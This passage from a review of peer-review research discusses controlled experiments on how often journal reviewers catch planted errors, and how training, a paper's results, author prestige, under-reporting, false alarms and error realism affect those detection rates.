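The groups returned Paper 2 at different rates, which is a concern mainly for the self-taught group. Schroter and colleagues suggest that people in this group who had not used their package may have felt unable to respond. Of the 120 who returned the paper, 103 said they had completed all five exercises. If less diligent people dropped out of this group but stayed in the control group, the package would look more effective than it was.

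A rough calculation suggests that dropout cannaccount for the whole difference on Paper 2. Reviewers who left after Paper 1 had caught 0.56 fewer errors than those who stayed. If a third of the self-taught group had left and nobody had left the control group, losing those weaker reviewers would have raised the self-taught group's average by about 0.2 errors, compared with the observed advantage of 1.00.

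The team made a similar check on the editors' grades. The missing reviewers in every group would have to be 0.46 points worse than the rest before the difference between the self-taught and control groups stopped being statistically significant. That is more than three times the 0.13-point gap between dropouts and the rest on Paper 1. The finding is therefore fairly robust, although people who leave because they have not done the exercises may differ from the rest in ways that did not show in their first review.

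The dropouts make it harder to say which kind of training was better. The self-taught group found slightly more errors on average in both later papers, and the package was cheaper to provide. But chance could easily produce a gap of less than 0.2 of an error in groups of this size, even before accounting for the dropouts.

### Later trials of training

Schroter and colleagues did not recommend that journals adopt their training. They thought something between a one-day workshop and a year of postgraduate study might work better, because earlier research had found that people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. That research was observational, however, and people who choose to study statistics may already be more careful readers.

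Bruce and colleagues searched for trials up to June 2015 and found only five of training, including mentoring and feedback from editors. Apart from the BMJ trial, all took place at the Annals of Emergency Medicine and were much smaller, analysing between 22 and 95 reviewers each. Bruce and colleagues concluded that training did not improve the quality of reviews. Adding a statistician to the usual reviewers did improve the final manuscripts, by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98), although this estimate rests on two small trials at one Spanish journal. An editor worried about statistical errors may therefore do better to add a statistician than to teach statistics to the usual reviewers.

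Cochrane extended the search to April 2022 and found ten randomised trials, eight with journal reviewers and two with grant reviewers. It rated its confidence in each result as high, moderate, low or very low. A low rating means the true effect may well differ substantially from the estimate.

| Kind of training | Outcome | Evidence | Difference from the comparison group (95% confidence interval) | Confidence |
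|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists | Share of required items that the article reports | 2 trials, 421 manuscripts | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | Moderate |
| Reviewer training | Errors found, of 9 | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | 0.55 (0.20 to 0.90) | Low |
| Reviewer training | Quality of reviews | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | 0.13 standard deviations (−0.07 to 0.33) | Low |
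| Reviewer training | Change in quality of reviews | 5 trials, 258 reviewers | −0.15 standard deviations (−0.39 to 0.10) | Low |
| Video course for grant reviewers | Agreement between reviewers | 1 trial, 75 reviewers | 0.14 points (−0.07 to 0.35) | Very low |
| Individual feedback for grant reviewers on their scoring | Change in agreement between reviewers | 1 trial, 41 reviewers | 0.18 points (−0.14 to 0.50) | Low |

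Cochrane rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for only one result, which was close to zero. Only the result for errors found has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and it comes entirely from the BMJ trial. Nearly twenty years after that trial appeared, Cochrane had no second randomised experiment on whether training helps reviewers catch errors. It gave low ratings because information about how researchers had conducted the trials was missing, the number of reviewers was small, and it doubted whether the measures of review quality were valid.

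Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested a short training video on 75 professors of public health and reported that it made their scoring more accurate and consistent. Cochrane later estimated the effect on agreement in a trial of the same size and kind. That estimate also favoured training, but its confidence interval included no effect. Agreement is a poor measure of error detection, because reviewers can agree when they have all missed the same flaw.

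*Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a longer course, closer to what Schroter's team had in mind. Schroter was one of the researchers. The 18-week course, for doctoral students in Berlin, consisted of 12 hours of lectures, homework, and 12 hours of workshops in which small groups and an experienced mentor reviewed manuscripts that the BMJ was then considering. Eighty students agreed to join the study. Each reviewed one manuscript alone before the course and a different one afterwards, and two BMJ editors graded the reports without knowing whether they were written before or after the course.

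The average grade rose by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, more than either kind of training produced in the earlier trial. The comparison is loose, because the editors in the Berlin study gave a single overall grade, while those in the earlier trial averaged eight items. The Berlin study also had no control group, so Rohmann and colleagues had to assume that the students' grades would have stayed the same without the course, although the BMJ's untrained reviewers had improved by 0.17 points with practice alone. Even after 18 weeks, the study could not establish that the students' reports were as good as those of the journal's own reviewers on the same manuscripts. Because those manuscripts contained no planted errors, the students' higher grades cannot be converted into a number of errors caught.

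## How a paper's results and authors change what reviewers catch

In the BMJ trial, all reviewers received the same papers, but only some reviewers were trained. Other experimenters have kept the errors the same and changed other parts of the paper, such as its results or listed authors. If similar reviewers catch more errors in one version than in another, the detection rate depends on the paper as well as the reviewers.

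### A typing error in a psychology paper

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested whether referees go easier on results they like. He chose referees from the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a behaviourist psychology journal, because he could guess their preferences. Behaviourists often recommended rewarding children for schoolwork. Critics had begun to argue that rewards could destroy a child's own interest in an activity, which almost all behaviourists denied.

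Mahoney sent 75 referees a short report of an invented experiment and got 67 reviews back. The experiment gave preschool children toys for solving puzzles and tested whether they stayed interested in puzzles once the toys stopped. One group of referees read that the rewarded children stayed interested, and another read that they lost interest, because Mahoney had swapped their data with a comparison group's. The introduction and methods were identical. A third group saw no results, and two more saw ambiguous results with a discussion that argued for one side or the other.

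Mahoney had not planned to measure error detection. His manuscript's methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table showed 12 children. He had overlooked this typing error, but once the reviews came in he counted how many referees had noticed it. Among the referees who saw welcome results, his figure is 25%. Boudreau gives about 31% for the same group and describes the contradiction as deliberate. Mahoney published only percentages, but the number of referees can be worked out from the group sizes.

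| What the referees read | Referees who mentioned the contradiction |
|---|---|
| Results that favoured rewards | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Results that counted against rewards | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| No results | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| Ambiguous results, discussion favouring rewards | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Ambiguous results, discussion against rewards | 4 of 14 (29%) |

The gap between 25% and 71% is large, but it comes from only 26 referees. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 to 70 percentage points. The difference is barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.047), and if one more of the 12 referees who read the welcome results had mentioned the contradiction, p would have been about 0.11. Mahoney also had not chosen this measure in advance, and he could have made many comparisons among his five groups, so one result just under the usual threshold is weaker evidence than it looks.

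The two groups that read ambiguous results don't fit the theory well. If referees check less carefully when they agree with a paper, those who read a discussion favouring rewards should have caught the contradiction less often than those who read the opposite discussion. They caught it more often, 54% against 29%, though chance could easily explain that difference too. The referees who saw no results aren't a neutral comparison either, because without the table they had only one chance to notice the problem, while the others had two.

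Boudreau adds that referees within each group disagreed widely, and that some may have preferred the results Mahoney expected them to dislike. With so few referees, one group could by chance have included more of the careful readers. The significance test accounts for this, but the result passes it only narrowly.

Mahoney's planned measures agree with the finding about the contradiction. Referees rated the methods an average of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the results favoured rewards and 2.4 when they did not, although the methods were worded identically. Their ratings of the methods also had a correlation of 0.94 with their recommendations. They seem to have formed an overall opinion of the paper and let it influence their judgement of each part.

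### An antibiotic trial with two outcomes

Three decades later, a team of orthopaedic surgeons led by Gwendolyn Emerson and Seth Leopold ran a much larger experiment of this kind and planted the errors on purpose. Leopold presented it at a congress on peer review, Science News covered the presentation in *Journal bias*, and the team published the experiment in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010.

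Researchers invented a randomised trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after joint replacement or spine surgery. All the patients supposedly received a dose before the operation, and half also received antibiotics for another 24 hours. Surgeons were still debating which approach was better, so either outcome would have been useful to them. In one version of the manuscript, one treatment worked better, while the other version showed no clear difference. Both versions contained the same five subtle errors in the same places.

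The team randomly assigned 238 reviewers at two journals, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, to one version or the other, and 210 returned a review. The journals had warned reviewers that they might receive a test manuscript sometime during the year and let them opt out, but nobody told them which manuscript it was.

Reviewers caught an average of 0.41 of the five errors (8%) in the version that reported a difference, and 0.85 (17%) in the version that reported none. Chance is a poor explanation for this gap (p < 0.001), and a rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true gap is unlikely to be smaller than about 0.2 of an error. Since the average was 0.41, at least 59% of reviewers who read the version that reported a difference caught no errors.

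Both rates are well below those in the BMJ and *Annals* experiments. They are weak evidence of how well orthopaedic surgeons review, because the team had made the errors subtle. The comparison between the two versions is more useful.

Reviewers also recommended publishing the positive version more often, 97.3% of the time against 80.0% for the other version. They gave its methods a higher average score, 8.24 against 7.53, although the methods sections were identical. According to Science News, the gap in recommendations was mostly at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where reviewers recommended the positive version 98% of the time and the other version 71%. At the other journal the rates were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

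At least three explanations could account for why the reviewers caught more errors in the negative paper. They may have read it more carefully. They may have noticed the same errors in both versions but mentioned them only when they wanted reasons to turn the paper down. Or they may have had a good reason to check the negative paper harder, since a trial that finds no difference may have been too small or too badly run to find one. Reviewers who go back to the methods to check this will find other errors there. The third explanation accounts for the higher detection rate without any prejudice.

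It is less clear how much reviewers' preference for positive results affects what journals publish. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* compared real submissions and found that studies with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.88). In Emerson's experiment, reviewers were about 1.2 times as likely to recommend the positive version, so the two results are compatible. Emerson's experiment is much better evidence of how many errors reviewers caught, because editors' decisions and publication rates don't measure that.

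### Two famous surgeons

Godlee's team found that hiding the authors' names at the BMJ made no detectable difference to how many errors reviewers caught. But reviewers have little reason to be less critical when they see an unfamiliar name. Kanu Okike and colleagues ran a stronger version of the test, published in JAMA in 2016. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), they wrote a fake manuscript with five subtle errors and gave it two prominent authors, both past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.

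The manuscript, which described a study of communication and safety during surgery, went to reviewers at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, one of the two journals in Emerson's experiment. Authors at this journal could choose whether reviewers saw their names, so the manuscript would not have looked odd with or without them. The team's trial registration, University of Washington's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, lists the predictions that reviewers who could see the names would recommend acceptance more often, score the methods higher and catch fewer errors. The team did not register the trial in advance, because it did not want reviewers to find out about it. The prediction about errors failed, so nobody would have made it up afterwards to fit the results, which is the usual suspicion when a trial is not registered in advance.

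In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike said that reviewers caught fewer than one of the five errors on average, whether or not they saw the authors' names. Contrary to prediction, the number did not differ between the two groups. The other two predictions held. Reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance more often (87% of 62 reviewers, compared with 68% of the 57 who did not see them). *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (Flemming, 2016) reports that this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Reviewers who saw the names also gave higher scores in all eight categories, typically by about one point out of ten, and seven of those differences were significant.

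| Experiment | Version | Average errors caught, of 5 | Recommended publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson and colleagues (210 reviewers) | One treatment did better | 0.41 | 97.3% |
| Emerson and colleagues | No difference between treatments | 0.85 | 80.0% |
| Okike and colleagues (119 reviewers) | Famous names shown | Under 1 | 87% |
| Okike and colleagues | Names removed | Under 1, with no difference between groups | 68% |

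Okike explained the low counts by saying that the team had made the errors subtle so that the paper would still seem good, and that reviewers may have been thinking about larger issues. Reviewers caught so few errors that famous names could not have lowered the counts much further. The experiment was also fairly small. If individual counts had a standard deviation of about 0.9, it would have had roughly a 75% chance of detecting a gap as large as Emerson's, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a gap half that size. So the names probably affected error detection less than the results did in Emerson's experiment, but they may still have had some effect.

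Recommendations to publish differed by similar amounts in the two experiments, 17 percentage points in Emerson's and 19 in Okike's. But the famous names in Okike's did not lower the number of errors caught, as they should have if reviewers catch fewer errors simply because they think well of a paper. This is some evidence that a negative result makes reviewers re-examine the methods, though Okike's experiment is too small to rule out the simpler explanation.

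An older trial, described by Boudreau, gives some reason to think that authors' names can affect how closely reviewers read. Robert McNutt and colleagues sent each of 127 manuscripts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* to two reviewers, only one of whom could see the authors' names. Editors graded the reviews written without the names higher, at 3.5 against 3.1 on a five-point scale, and the largest difference was in how well the reviewers had assessed the methods. This is weak evidence about error detection, because McNutt's team did not plant errors and later trials of blinding, in the late 1990s, mostly found no such difference.

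The evidence that names affect recommendations is much stronger. Boudreau also describes an experiment at a finance journal in which Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 people to review one paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Of those who sent a review, 59% recommended acceptance or minor revision when they saw only the laureate's name, 24% when they saw no name, and 10% when they saw only the co-author's. Okike's experiment had no version with obscure authors, so it could not have measured the effect of a little-known author's name. Huber's design would be worth repeating with planted errors.

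### Applying a rate to a different paper

Emerson's experiment randomly assigned reviewers to one of two versions of a paper that differed only in their results. Reviewers caught 8% of the planted errors in one version and 17% of the same errors in the other. The results must have caused this gap, apart from the small possibility of a chance imbalance between the groups. Each figure is therefore the detection rate for those reviewers on a paper with those results, not for orthopaedic reviewers in general.

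The detection rates in the other experiments must also depend, to some unknown degree, on the results their manuscripts reported. Baxt's invented report claimed that propranolol relieved migraine, and reviewers caught 32% of its major errors. They might have caught more if the report had found that the drug did nothing. We can't work out how many more from Emerson's figures, which are consistent with at least three possibilities. If a negative result doubles the detection rate, Baxt's 32% would rise to about 65%. If it adds nine percentage points, the rate would rise to 41%. If it helps only with subtle errors, the rate might have changed very little, because a reviewer who knows about randomisation would have objected to the midnight coin flip whatever the trial found.

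The strength of this argument depends almost entirely on Emerson's experiment. It was well designed and found a clear difference, but it used one invented trial, one set of five errors and reviewers from one surgical specialty. Mahoney's result agrees with it but is too imprecise to add much, and the two experiments tested slightly different things. Mahoney's referees read results that supported or contradicted their own school of psychology, whereas Emerson's reviewers had no obvious stake in either antibiotic schedule. Reviewers may therefore respond both to whether they agree with a finding and to whether the study found an effect at all.

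A manuscript's language may also affect how often referees catch errors. Povl Riis was one of the researchers who sent Scandinavian referees flawed reports in English or in their own language. Almost 20 years after the experiment, he told Science News that referees missed the errors more often in the English version, but he gave no figures.

For an editor whose journal receives mostly papers with positive results, the lower of Emerson's two rates is closer to the rate in everyday reviewing.

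## What counts as a detection

All the detection rates so far come from reading reviews. For a planted error to count as detected, the reviewer had to notice it, think it worth mentioning and write it in the review. A rater then had to recognise the comment as a description of that error. If any of these steps failed, the experimenters recorded the error as missed, and their figures do not show which step failed.

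Detection rates depend on what reviewers wrote as well as what they noticed, though people tend to quote them as if they measured only noticing. When reviewers are said to have missed 70% of the major errors in a paper, some did overlook the problems, but others may have noticed errors they didn't mention.

### Errors that reviewers notice but leave out

Boudreau calls Baxt's result "perhaps a lower bound" on detection because reviewers may notice errors they don't mention, and he thinks the count in Godlee's experiment is too low for the same reason.

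At least one of the BMJ's reviewers says she reported only some of the fatal flaws she saw. In 2015 Richard Smith cited the eight-error experiment in Times Higher Education as evidence that peer review does not work. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter that she had been one of the reviewers and had not known that the paper was part of an experiment. As she remembered it, she told the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, but they never asked. She was sure that many others had also chosen to "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and gone back to work.

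This is one reviewer's memory of a review from the 1990s. If the three flaws she reported were all among the eight planted ones, she scored above the average of two, and she says she knew of more. She also doubted that the researchers had taken covering letters into account.

Reviewers may notice errors that they don't report, so the detection rate is roughly the share of errors they notice multiplied by the share of those that they report. The BMJ trial found a detection rate of about 30%. At that rate, if reviewers report three quarters of the major errors they notice, they notice 40% of all the major errors. If they report half, they notice 60%. To have noticed 90%, they would have to leave out two of every three major errors they saw.

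The reviewers' recommendations make it hard to believe that they noticed many more errors than they mentioned. In the migraine experiment, the 67 reviewers who asked for a revision mentioned an average of 30% of the major errors. A reviewer who wants a revision has a strong reason to list the serious faults, because the authors will not fix faults they aren't told about. Some reviewers may have noticed that a midnight coin flip decided the treatment and thought it too trivial to mention, but they would then have misjudged a major error.

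The gap between the errors reviewers notice and the errors they report is probably larger for minor errors. Many reviewers leave a misspelled drug name to the copy editor, so the 25% detection rate for minor errors in the migraine paper is a poor guide to how many of those errors the reviewers noticed.

The word "perhaps" in Boudreau's claim is needed because raters can also credit reviewers for errors they didn't notice. A reviewer who asks for more detail about the patients in every paper could get credit for catching the migraine paper's missing inclusion criteria without having noticed the omission. The two raters in the BMJ trial agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same standard, but both may have accepted stock requests like this. The count is a lower bound only if the errors that reviewers notice but leave out of their reviews outnumber those that raters credit by mistake.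 That seems likely for most planted errors, though the experimenters measured neither number.

### How to measure the gap

Experimenters can find out which errors reviewers noticed but didn't report by interviewing them soon after they submit their reports. The interviewer first asks whether they noticed anything else, then shows them a list of errors and asks which ones they had seen. Reviewers who have just been shown an error may sincerely believe they spotted it earlier, so the list should include some errors that were not in their copy of the manuscript. If reviewers say they noticed a fifth of the absent errors, the experimenters know roughly how far to discount the other answers.

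Another way to estimate how many errors reviewers notice but don't report is to ask half of them to list every error they can find, even if they have already decided to reject the paper. This removes most of the reasons for leaving errors out, but it also makes reviewers search harder. Any extra errors this half reports would include some they would otherwise have missed, so the increase would be an upper limit on the number reviewers normally notice and leave out.

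Two studies of real trial reports give some idea of how direct instructions affect what reviewers catch. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared the usual peer review of 119 manuscripts with checks by early-career researchers using an online tool. The tool took them through nine points, such as whether the manuscript gave the details that a standard checklist for trials requires. Both groups were scored against the judgement of two experienced assessors. The early-career researchers caught 86% of the incompletely reported items and 61% of the cases in which the authors had switched the trial's main outcome. The usual reviewers caught 20% and 11%, respectively.

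Much of that difference must come from the tool, which told people where to look. A missing detail is also easier to spot than a wrong analysis when the detail is required. So the jump from 20% to 86% is probably much larger than the gap between noticing and reporting in the planted-error experiments. But it shows that an error can go unmentioned in most reviews and still be easy to find for someone who is asked about it.

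The other study suggests that a general instruction to look for errors would help less. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports for discrepancies, and a senior scientist checked their findings. Together the four identified 479 discrepancies. Of these, 62% were spotted by only one of the three readers, and 14% by all three. These figures imply that the average reader found about 46% of the discrepancies, or a smaller share if all four scientists missed some.

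These readers missed more than half of the discrepancies, even though they had no reason not to report the ones they noticed. They worked fast, with a median of 23 minutes per report, and a reviewer who spent two hours might do better. Still, given this result, the BMJ's reviewers are more likely to have noticed 40% of the major errors than 60%.

The effect of training in the BMJ trial is harder to interpret. The workshop also covered what the journal's editors wanted in a review, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewers reporting faults they would previously have noticed but left out.

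### Reviewers who stop early

Schroter and colleagues note that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to condemn the paper.

Reviewers who stop writing early have noticed more errors than they report, as Boudreau argues. If they stop reading early, the count may accurately record what they noticed, but it understates what they could have found. Greenhalgh seems to have done both, since she knew of more than three flaws and offered to look for others.

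Reviewers who did not want to reject the paper reported fewer errors than those who did, both in the BMJ trial (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) and in the migraine experiment. If stopping explained most of the missed errors, these reviewers should have reported the most, because they had no reason to stop.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because finding serious errors leads reviewers to reject a paper. The reviewers who rejected it would probably have reported more errors than the rest even if every one of them had stopped early. Their counts could still be well below what they would have reached by continuing.

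The migraine figures put a limit on how much this matters. If the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection would otherwise have mentioned 1.5 times as many major errors, or about 58% instead of 39%, the average for everyone who made a recommendation would rise from 34% to 46%. Even if those 117 had mentioned every major error, the average would be only 70%, because the other reviewers missed so many. Finding too many planted errors also can't explain why 16% of reviewers in Godlee's experiment mentioned none of the eight, although some of them may have given up on the paper for other reasons.

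Stopping early could therefore explain a good part of the shortfall among reviewers who rejected a paper, but little of it among the rest. An experimenter could measure the effect by planting biased randomisation in every copy of a paper and eight other major errors in only some of the copies. If reviewers stop early, they should mention the biased randomisation more often when it is the only major error.

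### Knowing about the test

Most reviewers in these experiments knew something about the test. Baxt's and Emerson's reviewers received a general warning, and reviewers in the BMJ training trial knew exactly which papers were part of it. Mahoney asked his referees to treat the manuscript "as though it had been submitted for publication", which implied that nobody had submitted it.

Schroter and colleagues noted that knowing about the study could make reviewers try harder or less hard. It may affect how much they write more than how carefully they read, because a reviewer who knows that no author is waiting for advice has less reason to write a long review, even if he has read the paper closely.

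The best evidence comes from Godlee's fifth group, whose members did not know about the study and did not perform significantly differently from the others. Boudreau says that the team invited roughly 60 people to this group. If about half replied, as in the experiment as a whole, the group produced about 30 reports. By a rough calculation, its average would have had to differ from the matching informed group's by more than half an error out of eight, or about seven percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant. Knowing about the study could therefore have shifted the 25% detection rate by several points either way, but it is very unlikely to explain why reviewers missed most of the errors.

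### False alarms

Suppose two reviewers read a paper with nine planted errors, and both mention the same three. One makes four comments and the other makes 40. Both have a detection rate of 33%, but three of the first reviewer's four comments are right, while the author has to work through all 40 of the second reviewer's comments to find the same errors.

The difference can be worse than wasted time. Suppose the paper contains 60 separate points that a reviewer might question, only the nine with planted errors are wrong, and each comment questions a different point.

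| | Reviewer with 4 comments | Reviewer with 40 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors mentioned | 3 of 9 (33%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Comments that are right | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Sound points criticised | 1 of 51 (2%) | 37 of 51 (73%) |
| Errors expected from choosing points at random | 0.6 | 6 |

The first reviewer found five times as many errors as someone choosing points at random would have. The second found half as many as random choice would have, and criticised sound points more often than faulty ones. An experimenter who reports only the detection rate would rank them equally. Machine learning researchers therefore usually report precision, the share of a system's claims that are right, alongside recall. Precision matters a great deal for AI reviewers, which can produce 40 comments as easily as four.

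Real reviews show something close to the second reviewer's pattern. The answer key in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* covered 1,071 items, of which 650 were adequately reported. Usual peer review caught 20% of the items that lacked required details, but it also wrongly faulted 23% of the complete ones. On this evidence, a reviewer's complaint about missing details was almost no help in judging whether they were missing. One possible reason is that reviewers often ask for more than the checklist requires. The early-career researchers wrongly faulted more of the complete items (39%), but they also caught 86% of the incomplete ones, so their complaints were informative.

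Counting false alarms in an ordinary review is laborious because someone has to judge each comment. Many comments are questions or suggestions, and some criticisms that match no planted error are correct, because the manuscript has natural errors too. In the study of discrepancies, the four scientists did this judging, and a discrepancy counted only if all four agreed that nothing in the report could explain it.

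Experimenters can send some reviewers, chosen at random, the same manuscript without the planted errors, and count how often they make the same complaints. If 55% of reviewers object to the randomisation when it is biased, and 15% object when it is sound, the error itself accounts for only 40 percentage points, because the other 15% would have objected anyway. Errors that were already in the manuscript appear in both copies, so their effects largely cancel out.

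Giving different reviewers different sets of errors, as Boudreau suggests, would achieve much the same thing. If half the copies have biased randomisation and the other half have a faulty analysis, each version serves as the clean copy for the other's error, and every reviewer still has an error to find.

None of the journal experiments included a clean copy or reported a count of false alarms. The closest measure is the editors' grades in the BMJ trial, which partly reflect how well reviewers supported their comments, but a well-supported comment can still be wrong. Boudreau also describes an experiment in which Kelly Cobey and colleagues resubmitted a published *Nature* article to several hundred journals, and nearly all of those that responded rejected it. Those rejections are not false alarms, because journals should reject a duplicate.

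Some of the other findings are also harder to interpret without a count of comments. Callaham's highly rated reviewers may have reported more flaws in the migraine paper because they were better at finding errors. They may also have written longer reviews with more criticisms of every kind, which could have pleased editors and matched more of the planted errors.

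## Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Even an exact record of which planted errors each reviewer noticed would apply directly to ordinary submissions only if natural errors were of similar kinds, about as hard to find, and about as numerous in each manuscript.

Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Authors have usually read their manuscript many times and corrected the mistakes they noticed, so several people have already missed any error that reaches a reviewer. Experimenters add their errors after this checking. They can make them subtle, as Emerson's team did, but they have no measure of how subtle natural errors are.

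### How many errors a manuscript contains

Baxt's migraine paper contained 23 planted errors, and each paper in the BMJ training trial contained 14. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the BMJ would not usually send its reviewers papers this poor. Its editors rejected many submissions without outside review, and would probably have done the same with a trial report containing nine major errors.

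How unusual these numbers are depends on what counts as an error. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, the 119 trial manuscripts fell short on an average of 3.5 of the nine points the researchers checked. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, 26 of the 50 unretracted reports contained no contradictions, but a few contained so many that the average was 2.6. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues showed 260 readers a published article that contained 39 contradictions.

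It is plausible for a paper to have 14 faults of some kind, but much less plausible for it to have nine that each undermine the study. The study of published corrections found six major errors in 127 articles. That count is a minimum, but it is far below nine per article.

Planting many errors in one manuscript could raise the detection rate, because a reviewer who finds one glaring fault may trust the authors less and check everything else. It could also lower the rate if reviewers stop early or keep their reports short. A reviewer who never lists more than three faults would score 33% on a paper with nine errors and 100% on a paper with three, even if they read both equally well.

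The experiments give little sign of a fixed limit on how many errors reviewers report. Reviewers caught about a quarter of the errors in both Godlee's test manuscript and Baxt's, although Baxt's contained almost three times as many. This is weak evidence, because the two manuscripts had little in common and some of Baxt's errors, such as misspelled drug names, take only a few words to report. A proper test would put different numbers of errors into the same manuscript. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the density of planted errors made the published rates too high or too low.

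### Errors outside the manuscript

Reviewers usually receive only the manuscript, so experimenters plant errors that a reader can find there. Natural errors may instead be in the data, the code, or analyses that the authors ran but did not report. Even when the patients were invented, a manuscript can describe a trial with no visible flaws.

The detection rates for planted errors therefore apply, at best, to errors that leave some trace in the text. If reviewers catch 30% of those, and half of all serious errors leave no trace, they catch 15% of serious errors overall. Half is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true share.

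Retractions give some idea of how the mix of real errors can differ from the mix of planted ones. *The effectiveness of peer review in identifying issues leading to retractions* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 160 retracted papers. The reasons for retraction, of which a paper could have several, involved the results in 92 papers, the data in 69, and plagiarism or duplicate publication in 58. Only 33 involved the methods or analysis, where most of the planted errors in the BMJ and *Annals* experiments belong. Retractions exaggerate the contrast, because journals seldom retract a paper merely for poor design.

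In the study of discrepancies, 19 of the 23 trial reports that journals had retracted for misconduct contained at least one contradiction, but so did 24 of the 50 unretracted reports. A contradiction is therefore a poor way to identify a fraudulent trial. A reader who suspected every report with three or more contradictions would have caught 70% of the retracted reports and wrongly suspected 34% of the others. If one trial report in a hundred deserved retraction, only about 2% of the reports this reader suspected would deserve it.

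Specialists can sometimes do better. *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal* suggests that statistical reviewers may recognise fraud from data that look too perfect. According to Akst, in *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed*, the anaesthetist John Carlisle applied a screening tool to 5,087 published trials and found about 80 that raised concern. This doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many equally suspicious trials reviewers had rejected.

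Reviewers can detect some errors only by checking a second document. Researchers are supposed to register a trial's main outcome publicly before they see the results, but some then report a different one. In the study of early-career reviewers, 36 of the 119 manuscripts had this problem. The journals' own reviewers seldom pointed it out, while the early-career researchers, whose tool included an instruction to compare the manuscript with the registry, usually did. *Discrepancy review*, a feasibility study of checking manuscripts against their registrations, found that pairs of reviewers wrote fairly similar reports about the substantial discrepancies. The closest equivalent among Baxt's planted errors is the citations to nonexistent papers, which a reviewer could detect only by looking them up.

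### Missing details in real trial reports

Studies of natural errors need someone to list the errors in each manuscript, whereas experimenters who plant errors already have that list. For the 119 trial manuscripts, pairs of researchers with experience of systematic reviews assessed the manuscripts independently and settled their differences by discussion. They checked for a switched main outcome and for problems with eight items from CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials. They were to mark an item as inadequate only if the gap would be a real barrier to including the trial in a systematic review, so the listed problems should not be trivial.

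The researchers later rechecked the 372 cases in which either group of reviewers had complained about an item the researchers considered adequate, and changed their minds about eight. This suggests that their list is fairly dependable, although they were checking their own work.

The journals' usual reviewers criticised 80 of the 421 inadequate items, or 19%. An item counted as criticised if any of the manuscript's reviewers raised it, and manuscripts had 2.5 reviewers on average. If reviewers noticed problems independently, a single reviewer would have caught about 8%.

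| What the manuscript should report | Criticised when inadequate | Criticised when adequate |
|---|---|---|
| How the random sequence was generated | 34% | 24% |
| Results for each outcome | 33% | 35% |
| Definitions of the outcomes | 28% | 43% |
| Who was blinded | 20% | 16% |
| How many patients took part at each stage | 18% | 21% |
| Trial registration | 11% | 12% |
| The main outcome as registered | 11% | 2% |
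| Harms | 10% | 25% |
| How staff were kept from knowing the next patient's treatment | 8% | 12% |

Reviewers did best on the random sequence, which fits the BMJ trial, where reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. But they did worst on a closely related point, whether staff enrolling patients could have known which treatment came next. Some of these percentages come from only a few dozen manuscripts, so their exact order means little. The range from 8% to 34% matters more, because it shows how much an average depends on which errors are included.

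For six of the nine items, reviewers complained more often when the information was adequate than when it was not, so very little of the 19% may reflect real detection. A reviewer who never complained would have judged about 5.5 of the nine items correctly, compared with 5.0 for the usual reviewers and 6.4 for the early-career researchers with the tool. This scoring treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which few editors would accept.

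Missing details are less alarming than most of the major errors planted in the BMJ trial, because researchers may have properly concealed the next treatment from staff but failed to report it.

In *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014) compared the first and last versions of 93 trial reports that BioMed Central journals had published in 2012. Every version and most of the correspondence were public. In 46 of the first versions, the authors had not said how they generated the random sequence, and 11 of those reports included this information by the last version.

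| Missing from the first version | Manuscripts | Authors added it by the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Generation of the random sequence | 46 | 11 (24%) |
| Concealment of the next treatment | 59 | 9 (15%) |
| Blinding | 57 | 11 (19%) |
| Calculation of the sample size | 41 | 9 (22%) |
| Trial registration | 43 | 22 (51%) |
| Harms | 62 | 2 (3%) |
| Trial protocol | 85 | 1 (1%) |

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (Moher and Altman, 2015) cites this study for the claim that reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. Altman co-wrote the study, but that figure does not appear in it. The share depends on which items one counts. The first four rows of the table come to 40 out of 203, or 20%, but adding harms and the protocol lowers the share to 12%.

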